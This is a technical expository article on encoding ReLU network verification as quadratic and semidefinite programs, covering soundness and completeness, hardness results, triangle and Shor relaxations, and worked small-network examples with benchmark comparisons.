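# Quadratic and semidefinite programming encodings for neural network verification

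## The question a verifier answers, and what sound and complete mean

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. A typical rule for a classifier of handwritten digits is that changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.1 must not make the network classify a particular 7 as another digit. Testing can disprove this rule by finding one bad input, but it cannot prove the rule, because the set contains infinitely many images. Interest in the problem grew after the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network err. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) sorts 39 verification methods by how they translate the network into a problem that a known kind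 of solver can handle. Five of them use products of pairs of variables, which leads to a quadratic program, and then pass to a semidefinite program, a tractable problem over matrices whose optimum bounds that of the quadratic program. Whether a bound is enough depends on what the verifier has to decide.

### Networks, queries and margins

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its output layer by layer, starting from the input vector h₀ = x. Each hidden layer computes hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights and the vector bᵢ holds the biases. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative entry with zero, so ReLU(c) = max(c, 0) for each entry c. A last linear step turns the final hidden layer into the output f(x). For a classifier, f(x) is a list of scores, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. *Verification of Neural Networks*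 (Bollig, 2026) gives an example network that uses three ReLUs to return the larger of two numbers, max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). For a = 3 and b = 5, the ReLUs output 0, 5 and 0, so the network returns 5.

Each ReLU has two phases, on (the input passes through unchanged) and off (the output is zero). Once we know every phase, the network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. Verification is hard only because we don't know the phases in advance.

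A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the outputs must satisfy for all of those inputs. An allowed input that breaks the property is a counterexample. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked such queries on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One query covers inputs where the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500. Other queries compare two inputs or two networks. Bollig's list includes fairness, where two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature must get the same decision, and the equivalence of a large network with a small one meant to replace it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues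 (2025) describe the standard file formats, ONNX for the network and VNN-LIB for the specification, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The most studied property is robustness, where the allowed inputs are those close to a reference input x̄. Closeness is measured with a norm. The infinity norm of a change is its largest entry in absolute value, so the inputs within radius ε of x̄ form a box in which each coordinate can move by up to ε, independently of the others. The 2-norm is Euclidean length, so the inputs within radius ε form a ball. The two norms can differ greatly in high dimensions. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, and a change of 0.1 in all of them has infinity norm 0.1 but 2-norm 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Linear inequalities describe the box and one quadratic inequality describes the ball, so the quadratic encoding can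 handle either, as Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang point out in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018).

For robustness the property comes down to the sign of a number. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. If the margin stays positive on the whole input set, that rival never wins. The verifier therefore solves, for each rival class k and correct class y,

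minimise f(x)[y] − f(x)[k] over all x with ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ε,

which makes nine problems for a classifier of ten digits. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, state the query in this form. Raghunathan and colleagues flip the sign, maximise the rival's score minus the correct one, and look for a maximum below zero. Only the sign of the optimum matters: a positive minimum margin proves the property, while a negative one comes with an input that attains it, and that input is the counterexample. (A minimum of exactly zero is a tie, which a strict inequality counts as a violation.) Minimisation costs little generality. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show how to fold any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs into a single number, by adding layers that take a minimum for each "and" and a maximum for each "or".

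### Two guarantees, and the parts that can lack them

A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Some surveys define the two words through errors instead:

| | The property holds | A counterexample exists |
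|---|---|---|
| The verifier returns "verified" | correct | missed violation |
| The verifier declines to verify | false alarm | correct |

Meng and colleagues call a verifier sound if it misses no violations and complete if it raises no false alarms. The first condition is the same as soundness above. The second matches completeness above if "unknown" counts as an alarm, because a verifier that makes neither error returns "verified" on every true property and declines to do so on every false one, so it decides every query. The two definitions of completeness differ for unsound tools. A program that always returned "verified" would raise no false alarms, so it would be complete under the error-based definition even though it produces neither proofs nor counterexamples. Meng and colleagues call a missed violation a false negative, while Li and colleagues call it a false positive because they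 treat a successful certification as the positive outcome.

Katz and colleagues need a third definition of completeness because they describe their method as a set of derivation rules. Their rules are complete if, for every query, some derivation ends in an answer. Whether a program reaches that answer depends on the order in which it applies the rules, so they separately give a strategy that guarantees termination.

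Both words also apply to the parts of a verifier, and a guarantee for one part does not carry over to the next. An encoding rewrites the network as constraints, and it is exact if the points that satisfy them are the network's true executions and no others. A relaxation deliberately enlarges that set, so its minimum is at most the true minimum. A positive relaxed minimum is therefore still a proof, but a negative one may come from a point that no execution produces. That makes the relaxation sound and, as a rule, incomplete. The solver can break either guarantee. Even on an exact encoding, gradient descent may stop at a stationary point that is not the global minimum, as Bunel and colleagues note. If the margin is positive there and the tool returns "verified", the tool is unsound. Rounding errors can have the same effect on a smaller scale, and with a time limit, a complete solver sometimes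 returns no answer.

### How hard the question is

Complete verifiers for ReLU networks exist. Bollig proves that the question is decidable by translating the network and property into a logic of linear inequalities over the real numbers, which has a decision procedure. A simpler argument is that a verifier can check every phase pattern. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns, and under any one of them the search for a counterexample is a linear program, which algorithms solve in polynomial time. Checking them all is impractical for the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, because 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

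Katz and colleagues argued that no method avoids this kind of growth on every query, unless P = NP. Their theorem concerns the search for a counterexample, which means deciding whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. This problem is NP-complete, so a proposed answer is quick to check and every other problem whose answers are quick to check can be translated into it. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three literals each. A clause with literals q₁, q₂, q₃, each 0 or 1, becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The negation of q is 1 − q. The sum of these clause values over n clauses equals n exactly when every clause is satisfied.

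The theorem is correct, but its first proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must force each one to behave like 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small ε. But the expression is zero at x = ½, so ½ also satisfies the requirement. The argument that a guessed input can be checked quickly also had a gap, because it didn't limit the number of digits in the input. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phases and use a linear program to find the input, which limits the number of digits. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant.

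Confirming that no counterexample exists is the complement of this search and is coNP-complete; *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states this for networks only four neurons wide. Sälzer and Lange find that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to any set of inputs that contains an open region, however small. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that with four neurons per layer, the problem stays hard even when the input is a single number between 0 and 1.

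So unless P = NP, every complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some queries. Typical queries can be easier, and Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the 300-ReLU networks. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish a network whose minimum output is zero from one whose minimum exceeds a stated positive threshold. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify a constant fraction of the robustness radius that a complete verifier would certify. A fast relaxation can therefore be tight on many networks, but cannot be guaranteed tight on all of them.

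### Relaxations in small numbers

A relaxation is an easier problem whose feasible set contains that of the original. For example, the smallest whole number c with 2c ≥ 3 is 2. A relaxation that allows c to be any real number has a minimum of 1.5, which is a valid lower bound on 2. The difference of 0.5 is the relaxation gap.

Useful relaxations usually have convex feasible sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The graph of a ReLU is not convex, because it contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2) but not their midpoint (0, 1), since ReLU(0) = 0. Convexity matters because every local minimum of a linear objective over a convex set is also a global minimum. The exact quadratic program of a network with undecided phases is not convex. Interior-point methods, the standard accurate algorithms for semidefinite programs, solve its semidefinite relaxation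 instead, which is not complete in general. Meng and colleagues write that these methods solve the quadratic encoding with both soundness and completeness, which would be right if the quadratic program were convex.

Most relaxations start from pre-activation bounds, which are lower and upper limits l and u on each ReLU's input. Interval arithmetic computes them quickly. For example, if a neuron receives c = 2a − 3b, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, then c lies between 0 − 6 = −6 and 2 − 0 = 2. This neuron is unstable because its bounds allow the input to have either sign. A neuron with l ≥ 0 is always on and one with u ≤ 0 is always off, so neither needs relaxing.

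For an unstable neuron with input c and output z, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed three linear constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ c, z ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

These constraints enclose a triangle, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. Applying them to every unstable neuron turns the query into a linear program (LP). If the neuron's input c has bounds l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle's corners are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). At c = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1. Bounds of −1 and 1 would halve this maximum error. Ehlers tightens the bounds by minimising and maximising each neuron's value over the LP, then repeats the process with the improved bounds.

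The semidefinite relaxation uses a different convex set, the set of positive semidefinite matrices. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalue. A 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and a number a in the other two places has eigenvalues 1 + a and 1 − a, so it is positive semidefinite for a = 0.5 but not for a = 2, where one eigenvalue is −1. Raghunathan and colleagues equivalently describe a positive semidefinite matrix as a table of dot products between vectors. This description also rules out a = 2, because two vectors of length 1 cannot have a dot product of 2. The set is convex because the average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, and the condition constrains all the entries of a matrix jointly.

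### A network with two hidden neurons

Raghunathan and colleagues compare relaxations on a network small enough to solve by hand. With their input radius set to 1, the inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], the two hidden neurons are z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the question is how large z₁ + z₂ can be. Four phase patterns cover every case:

| z₁ | z₂ | z₁ + z₂ equals | Largest value | Reached at (x₁, x₂) |
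|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 | (1, 0) |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | (1, −1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The true maximum is 2. Interval arithmetic alone puts each neuron's output between 0 and 2, which bounds the sum by 4. The triangle relaxation tightens this bound to 3. Both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, so the upper edges of the triangles give z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding these inequalities gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The linear program attains 3, for instance at x = (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, where both neurons in the real network output 1. The relaxation gap, the difference between the linear program's maximum and the true maximum, is therefore 1.

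To make this a verification query, suppose the correct class has a constant score of 2.5 and its only rival has the score z₁ + z₂. The smallest margin is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the property holds. The linear program returns 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, which doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute the property either, because the network's actual margin at x = (1, 0) is 0.5. With a constant score of 3.5, the same linear program would have proved the property.

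Relaxing each neuron separately cannot remove this gap, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region containing the graph of one ReLU between its bounds. At x = (1, 0), the linear program allows z₁ and z₂ to range independently from 1 to 1.5. The smallest convex set containing all executions of the whole network would give exactly 2, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) observes that constructing this set is no easier than answering the original query.

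*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measures how much tightness is lost on real classifiers by relaxing each neuron separately. In experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years, Salman and colleagues solved the best relaxation of this kind on networks that classify digits and small photographs. They compared the radius it could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. The attack radius was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger, and the optimal relaxation improved only slightly on a faster one from the same family. Part of that gap may be due to weak attacks rather than loose bounds, but the relaxation also fell well short on the networks where they could compute exact answers. The semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues is outside this family because it constrains z₁ and z₂ together.

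## Writing a ReLU network exactly as a quadratic program

The semidefinite relaxation can constrain several neurons together because it starts from products of network variables. Before any relaxation, these products let a few polynomial constraints describe the network exactly, without integer variables or a list of phase patterns.

### One neuron as three constraints

Write s for the number that enters a ReLU and z for the number that leaves it. Raghunathan and colleagues observed that z = ReLU(s) holds exactly when

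z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z(z − s) = 0.

Suppose first that z = ReLU(s), the larger of s and 0. Then z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s. Since z equals either 0 or s, one of the factors z and z − s is zero, so z(z − s) = 0.

Conversely, suppose the three constraints hold. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so z = 0 or z = s. If z = 0, then z ≥ s means s ≤ 0, so ReLU(s) = 0 = z. If z = s, then z ≥ 0 means s ≥ 0, so ReLU(s) = s = z.

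All three constraints are necessary. Without z ≥ 0, an input of −2 would allow the output −2. Without z ≥ s, an input of 2 would allow the output 0, and without z(z − s) = 0 it would allow 7. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) replaces the equation with the weaker constraint z(z − s) ≤ 0. The encoding is still exact because the other two constraints already prevent the product from being negative.

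In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) derive the same constraints from a small optimisation problem. ReLU(s) is the non-negative number closest to s, so it is the value of z that minimises ½(z − s)² subject to z ≥ 0. With a multiplier q ≥ 0 for the constraint z ≥ 0, the standard optimality conditions require z − s − q = 0 and zq = 0. Substituting q = z − s gives the three constraints above. Many papers call these complementarity constraints, because two non-negative numbers are complementary when their product is zero.

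The multiplier also leads to an equivalent form. With p = z and q = z − s, the constraints become

s = p − q, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0.

Here p is the positive part of the pre-activation s, and q is the size of its negative part. If s = 3, then p = 3 and q = 0. If s = −2, then p = 0 and q = 2. The constraint pq = 0 rules out every other way of writing s as a difference of non-negative numbers, such as 3 = 5 − 2. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, write the whole network in this form, in which every variable is non-negative. *(DNN)²* (2026) also starts from this form.

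Wang and colleagues mention another exact encoding, which adds a switch variable t for the phase and uses the constraints t(t − 1) = 0, (t − ½)s ≥ 0 and z = ts. The first constraint forces t to be 0 or 1. If t = 1, then s ≥ 0 and z = s; if t = 0, then s ≤ 0 and z = 0. Equivalent quadratic programs can have semidefinite relaxations of different quality, and they leave open which encoding relaxes best. The usual starting point is still the form with z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0, as in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025).

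### The program for a whole network

The set of allowed inputs also has a quadratic description. A number x lies between l and u exactly when

(x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0.

When l ≤ x ≤ u, x − l is at least zero and x − u is at most zero, so (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. Outside these bounds, both factors have the same sign and the product is positive. The bounds are therefore equivalent to (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which expands to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. In an exact program, the linear inequalities l ≤ x and x ≤ u would work equally well. The quadratic form is useful after relaxation, when a separate variable replaces x² and needs an upper bound.

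The same constraint can record known limits on the hidden neurons. Let αᵢ and βᵢ be lower and upper limits on the outputs hᵢ of layer i, which come from the pre-activation bounds by replacing negative entries with zero. For a network with L hidden layers, the query becomes

minimise c·h_L + c₀

subject to, for every hidden layer i from 1 to L,

hᵢ ≥ 0, hᵢ ≥ Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, hᵢ ⊙ (hᵢ − Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ) = 0,

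and, for every layer i from 0 to L,

hᵢ ⊙ hᵢ − (αᵢ + βᵢ) ⊙ hᵢ + αᵢ ⊙ βᵢ ≤ 0.

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector c is the correct class's row of the last weight matrix minus the rival's row, and c₀ is the difference of their biases, so the objective is the margin. At the input layer, α₀ and β₀ are x̄ − ε and x̄ + ε. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) states the program in this form. The program is a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP), a problem whose objective and constraints may all be quadratic, although here the objective is linear.

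The program is exact because, once the input is fixed, the constraints allow only one value for each neuron in the first hidden layer, then only one for each neuron in the next layer, and so on to the output. The feasible points therefore correspond one to one with the network's executions on allowed inputs, and the program's minimum is the true minimum margin. This requires the limits αᵢ and βᵢ to be correct. Loose limits keep the program exact, but an upper limit below a value that the neuron reaches would exclude true executions, possibly including the only counterexample.

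The program is also compact. One digit classifier that Raghunathan and colleagues tested has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. Its program has 1,134 variables and 350 product equations, although there are 2³⁵⁰ phase patterns. Stable neurons simplify the program further, since the constraints reduce to z = s for a neuron that is always on and z = 0 for one that is always off.

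For the network with two hidden neurons, where the question was how large z₁ + z₂ can be, the program is

maximise z₁ + z₂

subject to

z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) = 0,

z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, z₂(z₂ − x₁ + x₂) = 0,

x₁² ≤ 1, x₂² ≤ 1.

The triangle relaxation reached 3 at x = (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 1.5. That point is infeasible in the quadratic program because each product would be 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 rather than 0. At x = (1, 0) the constraints allow only z₁ = z₂ = 1, and the program's maximum is the true maximum, 2.

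### What quadratic constraints can express

A Euclidean ball would need infinitely many linear constraints, but the quadratic program can include it directly:

(x₁ − x̄₁)² + … + (x_d − x̄_d)² ≤ ε².

In the example, replacing x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1 with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 turns the square of allowed inputs into a disc. The maximum is still 2, because the disc contains (1, 0). Output specifications can be quadratic as well. For example, a specification might require a controller's output vector to stay within a certain distance of a target. Lan and colleagues list the ability to handle such specifications as one advantage of semidefinite methods.

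Wang and colleagues generalize the encoding. They assign a symbol to every quantity the network computes, relate the symbols by quadratic constraints, and relax the resulting program to a semidefinite one. Covering a new kind of network or property requires only new constraints.

One of their cases is metric learning, used for example in face recognition. The network maps an input to a vector z and scales it to length 1, giving z̄. The prediction is the class whose reference vector, or anchor, is closest. Let o be the anchor of the predicted class and õ another anchor, both of length 1. The difference between the squared distances is

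|z̄ − õ|² − |z̄ − o|² = 2(o − õ)·z̄,

because the squared lengths cancel. The prediction stands as long as this is positive. Scaling z to length 1 does not change the sign, so the verifier can minimise (o − õ)·z, which is linear in the network's last hidden layer. Verifying this kind of model is therefore the same problem as verifying an ordinary classifier.

Another case is the deep equilibrium model, which replaces a stack of layers with one layer that feeds its output back into itself, z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b). Passing bounds through such a layer means searching for a fixed point of the bounds, and the resulting bounds can be very loose. In a quadratic program, z can appear on both sides of the equation. Wang and colleagues use this to bound the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. To do this, they replace the exact ReLU constraints with the weaker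 constraint (Δz − Δs)Δz ≤ 0, where Δs is the difference between two inputs to a ReLU and Δz is the difference between the corresponding outputs. Every function with slopes between 0 and 1 satisfies this inequality, so the program can overestimate the constant.

Quadratic constraints can encode some other activation functions exactly, but not all. A ReLU capped at θ equals ReLU(θ − ReLU(θ − s)), so two copies of the ReLU constraints encode it exactly. Tanh involves exponentials, which quadratic constraints can only approximate.

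The paper's appendix incorrectly encodes the 1-norm constraint, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input. Wang and colleagues introduce a vector y with entries between −1 and 1 and require δ·y ≤ ε, where δ is the change. The inequality would have to hold for every such y, but y is a variable of the program and can be zero, so the constraint doesn't exclude any δ. A correct version needs only the linear constraints −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ for each coordinate and t₁ + … + t_d ≤ ε.

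### Where the non-convexity lies

Verification remains NP-hard when written as a quadratic program, and the difficulty comes from the product equations, the only nonconvex part. The objective and the linear inequalities are convex, and so are the limits on each variable, because their only quadratic term is x² with a positive coefficient.

The constraint z(z − s) = 0 makes the feasible set nonconvex. The points (s, z) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) lie on the ReLU's graph, but their midpoint (0, 1) does not. At the midpoint z(z − s) = 1, which violates even the weaker constraint z(z − s) ≤ 0.

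For a neuron with weight vector w and bias b, the product z(z − w·x − b) expands to z² − z(w·x) − bz. Its quadratic terms have a symmetric matrix in the variables (x, z), with zeros in the block for x, −w/2 along the rest of the last row and column, and 1 in the corner. A quadratic function is convex exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Lan and colleagues prove that this matrix has at most one. They delete the last row and column, which leaves a zero matrix. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix separate those of the larger one, so at most one of the larger matrix's eigenvalues can be negative.

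The matrix is simple enough to find that eigenvalue directly. An eigenvector (v, t) with eigenvalue λ satisfies

−tw/2 = λv and t − (w·v)/2 = λt.

For λ ≠ 0, solving the left equation for v and substituting into the right one gives λ² − λ − |w|²/4 = 0. The nonzero eigenvalues are therefore

(1 + √(1 + |w|²))/2 and (1 − √(1 + |w|²))/2.

Both neurons in the example have |w|² = 2, so each has a negative eigenvalue of (1 − √3)/2, or about −0.366. Every neuron with a nonzero weight has exactly one negative eigenvalue. Its sign matters more than its size, which depends on how the equation is scaled. The pre-activation and the output rise together along the corresponding eigenvector, and this one direction per neuron causes all the non-convexity. Splitting the pre-activation into p and q does not remove the non-convexity, because the matrix of the product pq has eigenvalues ½ and −½ whatever the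 weights are.

### What interior-point methods actually solve

In their survey, Meng and colleagues claim that interior-point methods solve this encoding soundly and completely, because they describe the ReLU constraints as convex. The midpoint calculation above shows that the constraints are not convex. The claim would also imply that P equals NP. Meng and colleagues put the running time of interior-point methods at up to the order of n⁶ for n hidden units, so if such a method solved the exact program, it would decide an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Elsewhere in the survey, they write that verification by mathematical optimisation has difficulties with completeness. Among the papers that use the encoding, Lan and colleagues call the QCQP "still non-convex", and Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network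 Verification*, describe its convex relaxation as incomplete.

The confusion is easy to understand, because interior-point methods apply to both programs. What they deliver is very different:

| | Exact QCQP | Semidefinite relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | no | yes |
| Solution found | possibly only a local minimum | global minimum of the relaxation |
| Relation to the true minimum margin | at or above it | at or below it |
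| If the value is positive | undecided | the property holds |
| If the value is negative | counterexample | undecided |

Suppose that in the example the correct class has a constant score of 1.5 and its rival has the score z₁ + z₂. The input (1, 0) gives a margin of −0.5, so the property is false. At (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off and the margin is 1.5. Small changes to this input leave both neurons off, so the margin is constant nearby and a solver that starts there may stop at this positive value.

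Li, Kazi and colleagues pass the p and q version of the exact program to IPOPT, an interior-point solver for general nonlinear problems. Every feasible point is an execution of the network, so its margin is an upper bound on the minimum, and a point with a negative margin is a counterexample. For proofs they rely on separate lower bounds from bound propagation. They relax pq = 0 to pq ≤ δ, with δ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, and report that this changes the bound by less than 10⁻⁵. Running the network on the input the solver found confirms whether it is a real counterexample.

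Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, met the same limitation outside verification. They wanted to find engine settings that minimise emissions, using a network in place of a slow simulation. When they gave IPOPT the ReLU network as an ordinary function, it had not converged after 3,000 iterations, but it needed only 25 for a network with a smooth activation function. They suspected that the kink in the ReLU caused the difference. Complementarity constraints replace the kink with smooth polynomials, which let them handle much larger networks than a mixed-integer program could, but with a guarantee of only local optimality.

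An exact convex program for verification exists, but it doesn't support the survey's claim. Brown and colleagues construct one over completely positive matrices, which are sums of products vvᵀ where no entry of v is negative. All the other constraints are linear, so the difficulty lies in requiring the matrix to be completely positive, which is itself intractable. Convexity makes a problem easy only if a solver can also handle its feasible set efficiently. Solvers can usually do this for positive semidefinite matrices, although Ueda and colleagues found that in networks of about ten layers or more, the semidefinite relaxation tends to lose the strictly feasible points that interior-point methods need.

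### A test on handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested their scheme on robustness in the 2-norm, where linear encodings are at a disadvantage. Their tool, ShenBao, solves the semidefinite relaxation with the commercial solver MOSEK. They compared it with BCP, a faster verifier that combines interval arithmetic with a limit on how far the network can stretch distances. The small network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and the medium one had layers of 128 and 64. They checked each network on 200 images of digits. They also used an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input step by step in the direction most likely to cause an error. No sound verifier can certify more images than the number that survive this attack.

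| Network | Training | Radius | Survived the attack | Certified by ShenBao | Certified by BCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ordinary | 0.3 | 181 | 126 | 58 |
| Small | ordinary | 0.7 | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Small | against PGD | 0.5 | 191 | 178 | 72 |
| Small | for BCP | 0.5 | 190 | 177 | 176 |
| Medium | against PGD | 1.0 | 179 | 142 | 0 |
| Medium | for BCP | 1.0 | 166 | 126 | 128 |

Over all 15 combinations of network and radius, ShenBao certified 2,053 cases and BCP 1,219. ShenBao's advantage came entirely from networks that had not been trained to make BCP's bound tight. On the medium network trained against PGD, for example, BCP certified none of the 200 predictions, although at least 142 were robust. On the networks that had been trained for BCP, BCP was slightly ahead in five of six comparisons.

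The results also show that the relaxation is incomplete. For the same network, 37 images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Each is either robust or has a counterexample that the attack missed, and ShenBao cannot determine which. Solving the exact quadratic program would settle the question for every image, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

Even the relaxation was slow to solve, averaging 102 seconds per semidefinite program for the small network and 426 seconds for the medium one. Each image needs nine programs, one per rival class, so the medium network takes over an hour per image if they run one after another. BCP processed all 200 images in about two seconds. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since BCP ran on GPUs and MOSEK on CPUs.

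## Turning the quadratic program into a semidefinite program

Every term in the exact program is either a single variable or a product of two variables. Raghunathan and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, a step known as lifting. All the constraints then become linear, and the only remaining source of non-convexity is a single condition on a matrix. The relaxation drops that condition.

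### Lifting one neuron, then a network

Take one neuron z = ReLU(x) whose input x lies between l and u. Stack the constant 1, the input and the output in a vector v = (1, x, z) and multiply v by its own transpose. The resulting matrix P = vvᵀ lists every product of two entries of v:

| | 1 | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | x | z |
| **x** | x | x² | xz |
| **z** | z | xz | z² |

The 1 in v puts the variables themselves in the first row of P. For x = 2, the vector is (1, 2, 2), and the rows of P are (1, 2, 2), (2, 4, 4) and (2, 4, 4). Every row is a multiple of the first, so P has rank one.

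Write P[xz] for the entry in the position of xz, and likewise for the others. The constraints of the quadratic program become

P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ P[x], P[z²] = P[xz], P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu.

Each of these is linear in the entries of P. The equation z(z − x) = 0, which made the quadratic program nonconvex, now only requires two entries to be equal.

A network with L hidden layers works the same way, with v = (1, h₀, h₁, …, h_L). Raghunathan and colleagues leave out the biases to keep the formulas short. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, write the program with them, as a minimisation of the margin. In the notation used for the quadratic program it reads

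minimise c·P[h_L] + c₀

subject to, for every hidden layer i from 1 to L,

P[hᵢ] ≥ 0, P[hᵢ] ≥ WᵢP[hᵢ₋₁] + bᵢ,

diag(P[hᵢhᵢᵀ]) = diag(WᵢP[hᵢ₋₁hᵢᵀ]) + bᵢ ⊙ P[hᵢ],

for every layer i from 0 to L,

diag(P[hᵢhᵢᵀ]) ≤ (αᵢ + βᵢ) ⊙ P[hᵢ] − αᵢ ⊙ βᵢ,

and P[1] = 1, with P positive semidefinite.

Here diag takes the diagonal of a block, so the equation involves only the product of each neuron with itself and with its own pre-activation. For the digit classifier whose quadratic program has 1,134 variables, the matrix has 1,135 rows and columns and 644,680 distinct entries. This growth in size is the method's main drawback.

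### What the rank condition did

A matrix P equals vvᵀ for some vector v that starts with 1 exactly when P is positive semidefinite, has rank one and has a 1 in its top left corner. *Sparse Cuts for the Positive Semidefinite Cone* (2026) gives this equivalence for quadratic programs in general. With the rank condition, the lifted program is equivalent to the original quadratic program. Dropping this condition gives a convex program known as Shor's relaxation. Park and Boyd (2017), in *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, trace the idea back to 1979. It spread after 1995, when Goemans and Williamson used it to approximate the maximum cut of a graph to within a factor of about 0.878. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, call the version for neural networks the canonical SDP to distinguish it from later variants.

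The bound is valid because every execution of the network corresponds to a feasible point of the semidefinite program. If v holds the values of an execution, then P = vvᵀ satisfies all the linear constraints. It is also positive semidefinite, since wᵀPw = (w·v)² is never negative. The semidefinite program therefore minimises the same margin over a larger set.

The larger set also contains matrices that no execution produces. Park and Boyd describe them in terms of probability. For every positive semidefinite P with P[1] = 1, there is a random vector (1, x, z) such that P[x] is the average of x, P[xz] is the average of xz, and so on. The relaxation then requires the constraints to hold only on average, so one outcome may violate a constraint if another satisfies it with enough slack. If every outcome had to be a true execution, averaging would not lower the minimum margin, because an average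 of margins cannot be below the smallest of them.

A random vector that takes only one value has a rank-one matrix, and allowing more spread allows higher rank. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) uses this to define a sequence of problems in which the rank of P is at most r. The problem is exact when r = 1, and increasing r can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. When r equals the number of rows of P, the limit has no effect and the problem is the semidefinite program. For smaller r, the problem is nonconvex.

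### Variables as vectors

A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so each row of P corresponds to a vector. Let E, X and Z be the vectors for 1, x and z. Then

E·E = 1, X·E = P[x], X·X = P[x²], X·Z = P[xz].

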